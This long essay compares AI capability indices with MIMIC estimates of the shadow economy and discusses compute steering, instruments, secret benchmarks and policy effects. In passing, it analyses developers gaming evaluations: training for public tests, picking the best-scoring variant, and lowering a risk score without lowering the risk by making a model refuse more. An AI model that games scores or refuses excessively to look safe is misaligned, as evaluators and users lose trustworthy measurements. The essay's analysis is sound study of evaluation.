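Analysts could refit the index using only benchmarks older than the models they measure. This would exclude tests designed around the newest models, but developers have had the most time to prepare for the older tests. Analysts could also try other curves. If the acceleration disappeared, that would be strong evidence of an artefact, but the changing mix of benchmarks could still explain an acceleration that remained.

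For now, the evidence favours a real speed-up in mathematics and programming, but it is much weaker for capability in general. Epoch AI itself cautions that developers explicitly targeted these two fields, where a computer can check the answers, and that other work may not have accelerated as much.

### People on the same scale

A single number also hides differences between models released at the same time. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires image understanding. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Lee reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, at 167, despite its lower general score.

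The failure is more fundamental when people take the same tests. Most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles but hardly better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do the reverse. In the formula, a higher C means a higher expected score on every benchmark, so people would need a higher C than the models to match the puzzle scores and a lower one to match the science scores. No choice of difficulties or slopes can fit both sets of scores.

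A version with four abilities can represent both results. It replaces αC with a weighted sum, so the logit becomes

λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − D

where each θ is one ability and each benchmark has its own four loadings λ. Fitted in August 2026 to AI models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, it produced abilities that its makers interpret as abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best AI models were above every human group in science, about level with skilled generalists on long tasks, and still below experts on the puzzles. The science result may owe more to breadth of recall than to an ability to do research.

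The extra detail requires stronger assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated fits initially produced different sets of abilities. They produced the same set only after the modellers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of ten fits placed some of the human groups differently. When a new model has few scores, part of its estimated progress comes from the assumption that new releases probably improve, not from its scores.

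## The dispute over MIMIC estimates of the shadow economy

Since 1984, economists have used MIMIC models to estimate the size of the shadow economy, which is production that people hide from the state, usually to avoid taxes or regulations. Friedrich Schneider and various co-authors have published estimates for most of the world's countries, including one set in a World Bank working paper. Other researchers have used these estimates to study topics such as corruption and trust. In *Shadow Economies around the World*, Medina and Schneider (2017) call the size of the shadow economy a core input for estimating tax evasion and therefore for deciding how to control it.

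The causes in their model include taxes, the size of government, unemployment and corruption. The indicators are the share of money that people hold as cash, participation in the official labour force, and growth in per-person official GDP (the recorded value of a country's production). They estimate that the average size of the shadow economy across 158 countries fell from 34.8% of official GDP in 1991 to 30.7% in 2015.

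Economists began to doubt the method soon after it was first used. Feige (2016), in *Reflections on the Meaning and Measurement of Unobserved Economies*, recounts how two economists reanalysed the first application, which covered 17 countries. The results were extremely unstable when they slightly changed the countries or years. They added that the latent variable could just as well be the growth of the welfare state.

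### Three studies reanalysed

Breusch (2005), in *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models*, re-examined three studies, one each of Canada, Italy and a group of Asia-Pacific countries. For Canada, Tedds and Giles had used a MIMIC model to estimate how the shadow economy changed over time and a separate model of the demand for cash to set its overall level. Cash-demand models assume that people pay for hidden work in cash, so they estimate how much cash people would hold for ordinary reasons and attribute the excess to the shadow economy.

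Breusch found faults in both the MIMIC model and the cash model. A computer fits a MIMIC model by improving an initial guess step by step, and small changes to that guess led to radically different estimates. The estimated changes over time came essentially from a single variable. The MIMIC model was identified, but it took its scale from the cash model, which was not. The data therefore could not determine the cash model's key parameters or the overall level of the shadow economy. Tedds and Giles accepted that these faults undermined their specific results.

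Breusch also examined differencing, or replacing each value with its change from the year before. Researchers do this because many economic series rise over time, so even unrelated ones can be strongly correlated. The latent variable is then the yearly change in the shadow economy, and the analyst has to add up the changes to get its size. An error of 0.2 points in the average yearly change adds up to 4 points after 20 years. A good fit does not rule out such an error, because the model measures every variable relative to its average and so contains no information about the average change.

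Undocumented transformations made some results depend on the units of the variables. This can happen if an analyst estimates coefficients from variables standardised to a standard deviation of 1, then applies them to the original variables. Entering a tax rate as 0.25 instead of 25 would then divide its contribution to the index by 100. The choice of indicators also conflicted with the model's requirement that their errors be uncorrelated. People hold more cash when their official income rises, so cash and official GDP are correlated for a reason unrelated to hidden work.

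Breusch concluded that the method was "subjective and pliable in practice" and "unfit for the purpose". Many of the faults Breusch identified lie in what analysts did before and after fitting the model, so they do not prove that every MIMIC estimate is wrong. But analysts need some steps of this kind to turn a fitted model into a percentage of GDP.

### The sign of the index

A latent variable has no natural direction or unit. If an analyst reverses its sign, along with the signs of all the loadings and causal coefficients, the model fits equally well. In the Italian study, Dell'Anno and Schneider set the loading of official GDP to −1. Setting it to +1 would have reversed the estimated effect of every cause and turned the growth they reported in the shadow economy into decline. Breusch therefore argued that this choice produced their finding that higher taxes enlarge the shadow economy.

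Dell'Anno and Schneider (2006), in *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models*, agreed that the choice determines the signs but did not consider it arbitrary. Choosing +1 would imply that higher taxes shrink the shadow economy, which they thought absurd given existing theory and evidence. They still considered MIMIC one of the best approaches available.

They are right that an analyst has to choose a direction. But if the analyst chooses it to match the expected effect of taxes, that effect is no longer a finding. The data can then show only whether other causes, such as regulation, work in the same direction as taxes. Feige also disputes the theory, because standard models of tax evasion predict that higher tax rates have an ambiguous or negative effect on evasion.

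Schneider (2016), in *Comment on Feige's Paper*, gives a better defence. The −1 loading on GDP reflects the idea that hidden work draws labour away from the official economy. If the analyst instead sets the loading on cash to +1, because a larger shadow economy uses more cash, taxes still enlarge the shadow economy in the estimates. That would make the sign of the tax effect a genuine finding. However, Feige (2016), in *Professor Schneider's Shadow Economy*, points out that Schneider had earlier described much hidden work as adding to official GDP, which would call for a positive loading on GDP.

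### From an index to a percentage of GDP

To turn the index into a percentage of GDP, Schneider and his co-authors calibrate it, which means scaling it to an outside estimate for one year, usually 2000:

size in year t = (index in year t / index in 2000) × outside estimate for 2000

The formula returns the outside estimate for 2000, whatever the MIMIC model contains. Feige calculated that the outside estimates account for more than 98% of the variance in the published figures. A large share is expected, because countries differ from one another far more than any of them changes in a few years. But it means a ranking of countries by these figures depends mainly on the outside estimates.

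The two economists disagree about whether anyone can trace those estimates. Schneider writes that he sent Feige the data, program code and lists of sources. Feige replies that the 165-page main list did not identify any original cash model, and that some of the listed sources appeared years after the values they were supposed to explain.

Another weakness of the formula is that it divides one index value by another, which makes sense only if zero on the index means no shadow economy. A latent variable has no natural zero. Suppose the index rises from −2.0 to −1.9 and the outside estimate is 30%. The formula gives 30 × 1.9/2.0 = 28.5%, a fall. If an analyst first adds 4 to make the index positive, the formula gives 30 × 2.1/2.0 = 31.5%, a rise of the same size. Adding 22 instead gives 30.15%.

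Something like this may have happened in 2010. Schneider, Buehn and Montenegro first reported that the shadow economy had grown between 1999 and 2007 in nearly all of 162 countries. They then published a revision with the same estimated coefficients, but in which the shadow economy had shrunk in nearly all of them. Feige found that each country's two series were mirror images around the outside estimate.

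Schneider explains that a spreadsheet error had reversed the sign of the coefficient on unemployment. Feige answers that the trends for 98 developing countries also reversed, even though their index did not include unemployment. The revision mentions a constant added to make the index positive, and Feige suspects that this played a part. An added constant can produce an exact mirror image of the original trends, but it would have to differ from country to country.

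In 2016, Marie-Astrid Maenhout tried to reproduce the index for 25 rich countries, using data that Buehn had supplied. In her estimates, higher taxes went with a smaller shadow economy. Seven countries had negative shadow economies in 2006, and Australia's was −242% of GDP. Dividing by an index value close to zero could explain the extreme figures. For example, scaling an outside estimate of 14% by an index that moves from 0.1 to −1.7 gives −238%.

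According to Feige, Schneider's estimates are also, on average, 2.5 times those of national statistical offices in former communist countries and eight times those in OECD countries. The official figures should be larger, because they also cover illegal and informal production, which Schneider's definition excludes. Schneider responds that the MIMIC figures include legally bought materials that GDP already counts, and suggests deducting about 20%. His estimates would still be 2 and 6.4 times the official ones. He also objects that outsiders cannot check the official figures, and that Russia's official figure doubled from 11.9% in 1998 to 24.8% in 2000. This is a fair criticism of the official figures, but it does not support the MIMIC estimates.

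*Implausible Large Differences in the Sizes of Underground Economies* (2017) later proposed a correction for the double counting. An abstract in the journal World Economics reports that the corrected MIMIC estimates are close to survey estimates. Because economists already knew about the gap between the two methods, this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### Official output as cause and effect

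Official GDP creates a feedback problem similar to the one steering creates. The shadow economy may reduce GDP by drawing workers away from official jobs, which is why the model uses growth as an indicator. But GDP also affects the shadow economy, since people who lose official jobs in a recession may turn to hidden work. GDP is also part of two of the model's causes, because Medina and Schneider measure government spending and trade as shares of it.

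Suppose official output falls from 100 to 90 in a recession while government spending stays at 20. Spending then rises from 20% to 22.2% of GDP as growth turns negative. An analyst whose model has a negative loading on growth will conclude that bigger government enlarged the shadow economy, which in turn caused the slump, even if nobody has hidden any output.

In *Shedding Light on the Shadow Economy*, Medina and Schneider (2020) addressed the problem by replacing GDP as an indicator with satellite readings of how bright each country's lights are at night. They used this indicator to test a modified model for 157 countries and compared its results with figures from 23 statistical offices. They report "stable and similar results", so the new indicator apparently changed little.

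This suggests that errors in recorded GDP were not driving the estimates, but the feedback remains. A recession can dim the lights too, and a government may raise taxes because hidden work has reduced its revenue. Taxes, a cause in the model, would then depend on the latent variable, so exogeneity would fail whichever indicator is used, even if the model fit perfectly. Using lights also weakens the argument for a negative loading, since hidden workshops need lighting as much as official ones do. And if outside estimates again set the scale, a new indicator could have had little effect on the levels.

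### Simulated economies

The true size of a real country's shadow economy is unknown, so nobody can check MIMIC estimates against it. *Measuring the unobservable* (Dell'Anno, 2022) therefore simulated informal economies of known size. Five randomly generated causes and a random disturbance determined the size of each economy, which in turn affected three indicators. In the simple version, the causes affected the indicators only through the informal economy, while in the complex version some causes also affected them directly. Dell'Anno fitted MIMIC models to series of 25, 50 or 100 periods, using two estimation methods, and calibrated them with two or three outside values.

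One outside value is generally not enough, because the analyst has to set both a unit and a zero point. With two values and only 25 periods, the better calibration method recovered the simple version well, with estimates that explained over 95% of the variance in the true series in more than 95% of cases. For the complex version, the success rate was about 90%. The standard estimation method found no solution in roughly 40% of cases, whereas the alternative always found one.

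In these short series with two outside values, the estimated trend had the wrong direction in 0.6% to 3.5% of cases for the simple version, depending on the method, and in 2.7% to 7.8% for the complex one. Noise in the calibration years can cause this. The main indicator rises by 5 for every percentage point the informal economy grows, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the informal economy grows from 30% to 30.1% between the two years, the indicator should rise by 0.5. But if the noise falls by 1, the indicator falls by 0.5, and the analyst calculates a loading of −5 instead of 5, which inverts the whole series.

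A third outside value makes such reversals rarer. Dell'Anno also recommends checking the signs against "unquestionable" theories or evidence, but economists disagree about which theories meet that standard.

The simulations show that MIMIC can work when its assumptions hold. They do not test it against feedback, because the causes were random numbers that could not respond to the informal economy. They also do not test it against poor calibration, because Dell'Anno assumed that the outside values were accurate. Dell'Anno now regards national accounts as the most reliable source and MIMIC as a complement for periods or sectors that the accounts do not cover.

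### Benchmarks and national economies

Capability indices need calibration too. Epoch AI sets the values of its index's two reference models by convention, so a rise from 150 to 165 is not a 10% gain in capability. An analyst who wants real units has to calibrate the index against something like METR's time horizons, and the result can be no more reliable than those estimates. The direction of an index is rarely in doubt for capability, since more capable AI models should get higher scores, but it is less clear for risk, because frequent refusals can indicate either safety or needless caution.

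Users also have to know what went into an index. Feige criticises researchers who regress Schneider's estimates on possible causes of the shadow economy, some of which the MIMIC model already contains. Regressing a MIMIC capability index on compute would be circular in the same way, because it would return the compute coefficient already in the model, whether or not that coefficient is right. In the earlier example, without steering, the index is 0.8 times the average score plus 0.1 times log compute, so its slope on log compute is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. With steering, the fitted index is 0.75 times the average score plus 0.2 times log compute, and the slope is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.8.

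Economists have one advantage over AI researchers, because the shadow economy is an amount of money that audits and surveys can partly measure, while capability has no independent unit. But economists depend on the few traces that hidden work leaves in official records, whereas AI researchers can write a new benchmark, keep it from developers and test many AI models on it. They can also train copies of the same AI model with different amounts of compute, while economists cannot observe Italy in the 1990s under lower taxes.

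## Research designs that can restore identification

Existing scores and compute figures alone cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of steering. The analyst has to add an outside source of variation in compute, control over the training, tests that developers could not prepare for, or an assumption about d, the strength of the developer's response to scores. These additions fix different problems, and some improve the measurement of capability but barely reduce the error in the estimate of γ.

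### Compute that varies for unrelated reasons

An instrument is an observed variable that changes compute but is otherwise unrelated to capability and scores. In the steering rule x = w + d·s, the ideal instrument would be w, the part of log compute that developers decide on other grounds. In the feedback example, where γ and d are both 0.5, an extra unit of w raises log compute by 4/3 units, because developers respond to the higher score with yet more compute. It raises the average score by 2/3. Dividing one by the other gives the true effect:

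cov(s, w) / cov(x, w) = (2/3) / (4/3) = 0.5

An ordinary regression of scores on compute gave 0.8.

The analyst doesn't need to observe all of w. Any component of it, such as a delay in chip deliveries, can serve as an instrument and give the same ratio if it is unrelated to ζ and ε, but the estimate is less precise. In the example, the standard error is about 0.75/√(an), where n is the number of independent AI models and a is the share of the variance of w that comes from the instrument. A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about 56 AI models if the analyst observes all of w, and about 1,125 if the instrument accounts for 5% of its variance.

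Bollen (1996), in *An Alternative Two Stage Least Squares (2SLS) Estimator for Latent Variable Equations*, adapts the method to latent variables. The analyst gives capability the unit of one benchmark, so that y₁ = η + ε₁, and then replaces η in the capability equation with y₁ − ε₁:

y₁ = γx + (ζ + ε₁)

Only the terms in brackets are now unobserved. The equation can be estimated with two ordinary regressions, one that predicts compute from the instruments and another that regresses y₁ on that predicted compute. The instruments must be correlated with x and uncorrelated with everything in the brackets, and there must be at least as many instruments as explanatory variables.

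Bollen usually finds instruments among the model's other observed variables. In a steered MIMIC model, the other three benchmarks can't serve as instruments because, although they correlate with compute, they also contain ζ. Using the second benchmark as an instrument in the feedback example gives cov(y₁, y₂)/cov(x, y₂) = 2.02/1.78 = 1.14, which is further from 0.5 than the ordinary regression estimate. The instrument therefore has to come from outside the model.

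The method does not require normally distributed variables, and it corrects for random errors in x. This correction is useful for AI data because x is compute, which outsiders have to estimate for many models. The method does not correct for direct effects. If compute adds δ₁ points to the first benchmark without changing capability, the estimate is γ + δ₁ instead of γ, so the analyst still needs a benchmark known to be free of direct effects.

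#### Rain, export rules and wages

In the summer of 2025, heavy rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete at a data centre in Denton, Texas, that the cloud company CoreWeave planned to lease to OpenAI. Construction fell 60 days behind, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) estimates that the site's capacity grew from the equivalent of 65,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 to 253,000 by July 2026.

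Rain is a promising instrument because it does not respond to benchmark scores, but a rain delay can affect capability other than by reducing w. Researchers may use the wait to improve the algorithms for the next AI model. Suppose this raises capability by 0.2 for each unit of w lost to rain. In the feedback example, the estimate then drops from 0.5 to 0.33. If the delay instead takes compute away from their experiments, the algorithms get worse and the estimate is too high.

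It is also unclear whether the rain changed the compute used to train any particular AI model, since OpenAI could have trained it elsewhere. A single delay affects one company at one time, so comparing its AI models before and after would also capture everything else that changed. An analyst would need many such delays at different companies. Dated construction records like Epoch AI's, which draw on satellite images and company disclosures, would be a good place to look for them.

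Export rules are weaker candidates. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US framework of January 2025 that placed the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The government withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect, so it could have affected compute only by changing what developers expected. In 2026, a government letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. That rule fails both requirements, since it restricted who could use the models, not how much compute went into them, and it applied to those models because they were so capable.

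A limit on chip sales to certain countries would at least change compute directly. But it would also give developers in those countries a strong reason to invent methods that need less compute. This would raise ζ where compute is scarce, so an estimate that used the limit as an instrument would understate γ.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used an instrument on data from AI companies to study a different question, how readily companies replace researchers with compute when researchers become more expensive. The paper notes that a general rise in researchers' productivity could raise both their relative cost and the compute each of them uses, so it uses local wages for skilled labour as an instrument for the ratio of researchers' wages to the price of compute. This works only if local wages affect the mix of compute and staff through that ratio alone.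 This is doubtful, since wages may be high in a city because its researchers are more productive.

The paper has 27 observations. The first-stage F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 125 in one version of the analysis and 9.9 in another, just below the customary minimum of 10. Data on AI companies can therefore support an instrument, but samples this small make it hard to check.

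### Experiments with one recipe

Researchers who train the AI models themselves can set compute in advance, so no score can influence it and d is zero by design. They usually train a suite, a set of AI models of several sizes that share one recipe (the same architecture, data and training method). Everything that would normally be part of ζ is then nearly the same across the suite.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) introduces such a suite, Chinese-Pythia, to study how a language model's size affects its ability to predict human reading behaviour. Its five models range from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese text. Existing models were unsuitable because they differed in architecture, data and tokenization as well as in size.

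*DataDecide* (2025) varies two causes, training corpus and model size, and includes every combination of 25 corpora and 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The two causes are therefore uncorrelated, so a bias in one coefficient cannot spread to the other.

Small suites can still give imprecise estimates. Suppose five AI models are evenly spaced over a hundredfold range of compute and deviate from a straight line only because of test errors of the size in the feedback example. If one unit of log compute is a factor of ten, the standard error of γ is 0.28. Researchers would have to repeat the whole suite eight times, with independent errors, to reduce it to 0.1.

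The γ from a suite trained with a fixed recipe is the effect of more compute when nothing else changes, which is narrower than what developers usually want to know. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) trained AI models of 14 and 92 million parameters with one recipe, then tried other settings on its smaller datasets. Longer training and stronger regularisation (a restraint against memorising the data) worked better in most cases, so the fixed recipe was not the best one across the range. A developer who adjusts the recipe at each size should gain more wherever the fixed recipe is a poor fit.

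#### From small models to the frontier

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of any training change, for a particular recipe, as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. An experiment on small AI models measures this difference for a small recipe. Applying the result to a large recipe requires the separate assumption that the difference is the same, which only experiments at larger scale can test.

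Small training runs have a mixed record of predicting the results of larger ones. DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But König and colleagues also cite several studies in which such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, and one in which conclusions about the best data no longer held when other settings changed. *DataDecide* found that predicting results from small experiments takes much less compute for some benchmarks, such as MMLU, than for others, such as HellaSwag.

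Frontier models take far more than a thousand times the training compute of the largest Chinese-Pythia model. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Llama 3 70B has 50 times as many parameters as that model, and Meta trained it on about 500 times as many tokens, so it took about 25,000 times the compute. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the best current AI models are well beyond it.

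König and colleagues add that small AI models cannot be used to study an ability that appears only above a certain size. But some abilities that seem to require a large model may only require familiarity with the test. When Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt fine-tuned every AI model in their experiments on the same material, accuracy on MMLU started to rise at a much smaller size, according to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

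Fixed-recipe suites are therefore good evidence that compute raises capability, but not of how much it does so at the frontier. Leading laboratories could find out by randomly choosing which of their medium-sized training runs get twice the planned compute. The random choice would be an almost perfect instrument for compute. The drawback is that some of the extra compute would go to unpromising AI models, which steering is meant to prevent.

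### The same preparation for every model

Equal preparation, the common fine-tuning described earlier, deals with direct effects. It assumes that after enough common training, earlier practice no longer matters.

How well common training works depends on how much practice a model already had. *Leaderboard Incentives* uses a curve on which the logit of a model's score, after rescaling between a floor and a ceiling, rises with β·log(1 + e), where e is the number of training steps on the task and β is the rate of learning. If two models are equally capable, but one has had no practice and the other's developer gave it 100 steps, the gap between their logits is β·log(101), or 4.6β. If the evaluator then gives both another 3,000 steps, the gap shrinks to β·log(3,101/3,001), or 0.03β. But if the developer had already given the second model 30,000 steps, the same extra training would shrink the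 gap only from 10.3β to 2.4β, which is almost a quarter of its original size.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, common training improved agreement most clearly for benchmarks that had looked like outliers. The average agreement (Kendall's τ) between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74, and agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

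Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the table of scores becomes "essentially rank one", meaning that a single number per AI model is enough to reproduce it. This somewhat overstates the result for all 61 models, because the second principal component fell from 13% of the variance to 7%, which is still noticeable. The description fits the Qwen family better, where the second component accounts for only 2%.

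#### Incentives and side effects

Giving every model the same preparatory training could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* compares the effort needed to overtake the next model on a leaderboard with the reward for doing so. Under ordinary evaluation, the competition does not settle because overtaking takes too little effort. Common training makes each further point harder to gain. Once the reward for overtaking no longer exceeds the effort at any rank, the only stable outcome is that no developer trains for the test, and the ranking follows capability.

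The proof assumes that training for a test brings diminishing returns and that a stronger model's advantage, measured in training steps, does not shrink at higher scores. Both assumptions were consistent with data from five sizes of Qwen2.5 on WinoGrande. The number of extra steps needed to change the ranking rose from 18 without common training to 384,668 after 3,000 common steps. The second figure comes from extending fitted curves to more than a hundred times the observed training, so its exact value is unreliable. The theory also leaves out noise in the scores and assumes that developers know one another's capabilities.

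Evaluators have to choose the training material, and their choice can affect the results. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on the same test varied by over 16%. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1%. The method also does not need a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack.

The method is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for every combination of 61 AI models and 24 benchmarks, for a total of 4,392 training runs. Some commercial developers do not readily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so the method is hardest to apply to the models whose capability scores attract the most attention.

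It also changes what the score means. König and colleagues object that the score then measures how well an AI model adapts to the test rather than how capable it is. Adaptability is the right thing to measure for someone who plans to fine-tune a model, but not for a regulator worried about what a released model can do today.

Equal preparation does not correct γ either. The feedback example has no direct effects to remove, and the slope on compute would stay at 0.8 because developers still gave more compute to AI models with better methods.

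### Tests that developers have not seen

An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the AI models can instead try to keep developers from preparing for some of the benchmarks. A few benchmarks that have not influenced training are enough to separate capability from targeting, provided their errors are unrelated. It is hard to keep benchmarks from influencing training once people care about the results.

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test, the developer will train for its tasks and has no reason to work on others. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random and in secret, the developer's best strategy is to do well on every task that might be drawn. That can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know about,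 as long as the developer believes the evaluator might know about them.

Society loses at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks that matter. B is the largest possible difference between two AI models' scores on a task, which is 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. The distance is the share of probability that the developer puts on the wrong tasks. If B is 1 and the distance is 10%, the loss is at most 0.4. This guarantee is loose, but it shows that secrecy depends on what the developer can guess about the test. A developer who correctly guesses that the test covers only coding will train only for coding, even without seeing a question.

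A single random task gives a very noisy score. Averaging k tasks reduces the variance to about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of scores across tasks, but it also shows the developer more tasks, kt of them after t rounds. The bound on the loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and eight in each round, the bound reaches a sixth of its maximum after ten rounds and half after fifty.

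New questions of the same kind do not stop this, because the developer is learning which kinds of task appear. The evaluator has to keep finding neglected kinds and adding them, for example from users' reports of failures. Truong and colleagues call the speed of this correction ρ and derive the number of tasks that minimises the sum of the variance and the loss from leakage:

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

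With 400 tasks, a σ of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.1, the best choice is three or four tasks per round. If the evaluator corrects gaps twice as fast, the best number is about five. A "task" here can be an entire benchmark rather than a single question. The formula also gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of lost social value, which is a modeling choice.

Truong and colleagues then simulated 200 rounds using 48 AI models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro. They estimated eight underlying skills and hid from the evaluator every task that needed any of four of them. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The simulated developer was programmed to follow the theory, so the result is better evidence for the mathematics than for what companies will do. Real evaluators are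 also slow to widen their tests. HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model evaluations, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

#### Secret questions, published methods

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The publisher of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, protects the current questions but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST likewise tests face-recognition software on data vendors never see, then publishes the results.

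AI models are harder to test in secret than students. A student forgets most of the questions, but a company that runs its AI model on its own servers receives every question and can store it. Google DeepMind's test inside a cryptographic box is one attempt to prevent this. Keeping a test private also hides its mistakes. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had access to them. If the company that runs a private test also sells services to the developers it ranks, outsiders have few ways to detect favouritism.

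Changing the questions constantly does not prevent selection either. Singh and colleagues criticise the private testing of variants on Chatbot Arena, where users write new prompts all the time.

Even a perfectly secret benchmark would not recover γ. In the feedback example, regressing scores from a fifth, unseen benchmark on log compute lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.74, because it removes only the part of the bias that comes from luck. Finding out what caused capability requires an instrument or an experiment, though an unseen test does improve its measurement.

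### Assuming a strength of steering

An analyst who has only public data can still ask how the answer depends on d. For any assumed value of d, the steering rule gives w = x − d·s, which the analyst can calculate for each AI model and use as the instrument. Substituting it into cov(s, w)/cov(x, w) gives

γ = (cov(s, x) − d·var s) / (var x − d·cov(s, x))

In the feedback example, var x and var s are both 20/9 and cov(s, x) is 16/9. These figures do not change from row to row in the table, because every row describes the same data:

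| Assumed d | Implied γ | Log compute needed to raise capability by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 8 |

If d is between 0 and 0.5, then γ is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the data support every value in that range equally. If we know only that d is below 0.75, compute could be only one-sixth as effective as the ordinary regression suggests.

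The table is more useful for testing a qualitative claim. The implied γ reaches zero when d equals cov(s, x)/var s, which is 0.8 here. A sceptic who claims that compute has no effect must therefore believe that developers add at least 0.8 units of log compute for every extra point. If a unit is a factor of ten, that means more than six times the compute for one point. People who know how laboratories plan their training can judge whether this is plausible more easily than they can judge whether exogeneity holds.

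If developers use compute to improve weak results, d is negative. At d = −0.5, the same data imply a γ of 0.93. Starting the table at d = 0 therefore means assuming that steering favors success.

All these figures assume that w is unrelated to ζ and to luck on the tests. If companies with large budgets also hire better researchers, w and ζ are correlated, and the analyst has to subtract their covariance from the numerator. With a covariance of 0.2, the entry for d = 0.5 drops from 0.50 to 0.35. The range from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore covers only one fault and leaves out sampling error.

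The formula also applies to steering during an AI model's own development. If developers respond to the previous model's score instead, the analyst must calculate w from that earlier score, and so needs to know which model preceded which.

Laboratories could narrow the range without revealing their methods. If one showed from its records that d was between 0.1 and 0.3, γ in the feedback example would be between 0.66 and 0.76.

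## Forecasts, risk thresholds and an index that becomes a target

How much a wrong causal coefficient matters depends on what people use it for. It can still help forecast the score of a planned AI model if developers keep behaving as they have. But a government that wants to limit capability by limiting compute needs to know what will happen when the limit changes developers' behaviour.

### Forecasts and interventions

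In the feedback example, one more unit of log compute raises capability by 0.5, but the fitted coefficient is 0.8. The fitted coefficient still gives better forecasts. Predicting each AI model's average score as 0.8 times its log compute gives an average squared error of 0.8, compared with 1.0 using the true effect of 0.5. A large amount of compute is partly a sign that the AI model did well in early tests, and the higher coefficient uses that information.

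A policy can break the link between early scores and compute. Two ways of reducing compute have different effects:

| Policy | Change in log compute | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|
| A rule fixes compute one unit lower | −1 | −0.50 |
| Planned compute w falls by one unit and steering continues | −1.33 | −0.67 |

The second row might describe a tax on chips. Lower capability leads to lower scores, and developers respond by cutting compute further. The rule in the first row prevents this response. An analyst who expects either policy to reduce capability by 0.8 overstates the rule's effect by 60% and the tax's effect by 20%.

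### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas objected to the common practice of evaluating new economic policies by assuming that relationships estimated from past data would still hold. People's decisions depend on the policies they face, so a new policy can change those relationships. One of Lucas's examples was the historical link between high inflation and low unemployment. If a government deliberately raises inflation, workers and companies will come to expect it, and the link may disappear.

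The same could happen to a capability index. Suppose a government requires expensive audits for AI models with high scores. Developers may then hold back compute from AI models that do well in early tests and spend it on weaker ones. If the strength of steering, d, changes from 0.5 to −0.5, the fitted coefficient falls from 0.8 to zero, even though compute raises capability as much as before. A forecaster who relied on the old coefficient would expect AI models with two more units of log compute to score 1.6 points higher, but on average they would score no higher. An analyst who re-estimated the coefficient after the change might conclude that limits on compute are pointless.

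The true effect, γ, stays the same in this example because it describes how training works. In practice, a rule might also change γ by leading developers to spend compute on abilities the index does not measure. Past data cannot show how strongly developers would respond to a rule none of them has faced. The response may be small if little depends on the index, so Lucas's argument is a reason to expect errors but does not show how large they will be.

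### When developers want a low score

A high capability score attracts customers, while a high risk score may delay a release. A developer may therefore try to raise capability scores but lower risk scores, and some ways of lowering a risk score also reduce the risk itself.

Let x now be the amount of safety training and η the latent risk. Each unit of safety training lowers risk by 0.5, and developers add half a unit for every extra point on the risk index. With the variances from the feedback example, the fitted coefficient is

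(−0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.25 × 1) = 0

Safety training appears useless because the riskiest AI models receive the most of it. Medical researchers have the same problem when the sickest patients get the strongest drugs.

Developers can also lower the risk score without lowering the risk. A company that tests ten equally risky variants and releases the one with the lowest average score will understate its risk by 0.69, the same amount by which picking the highest capability score overstates capability. Because safety benchmarks reflect more than one factor, a company might also improve a single risk index just by making its AI model refuse more requests.

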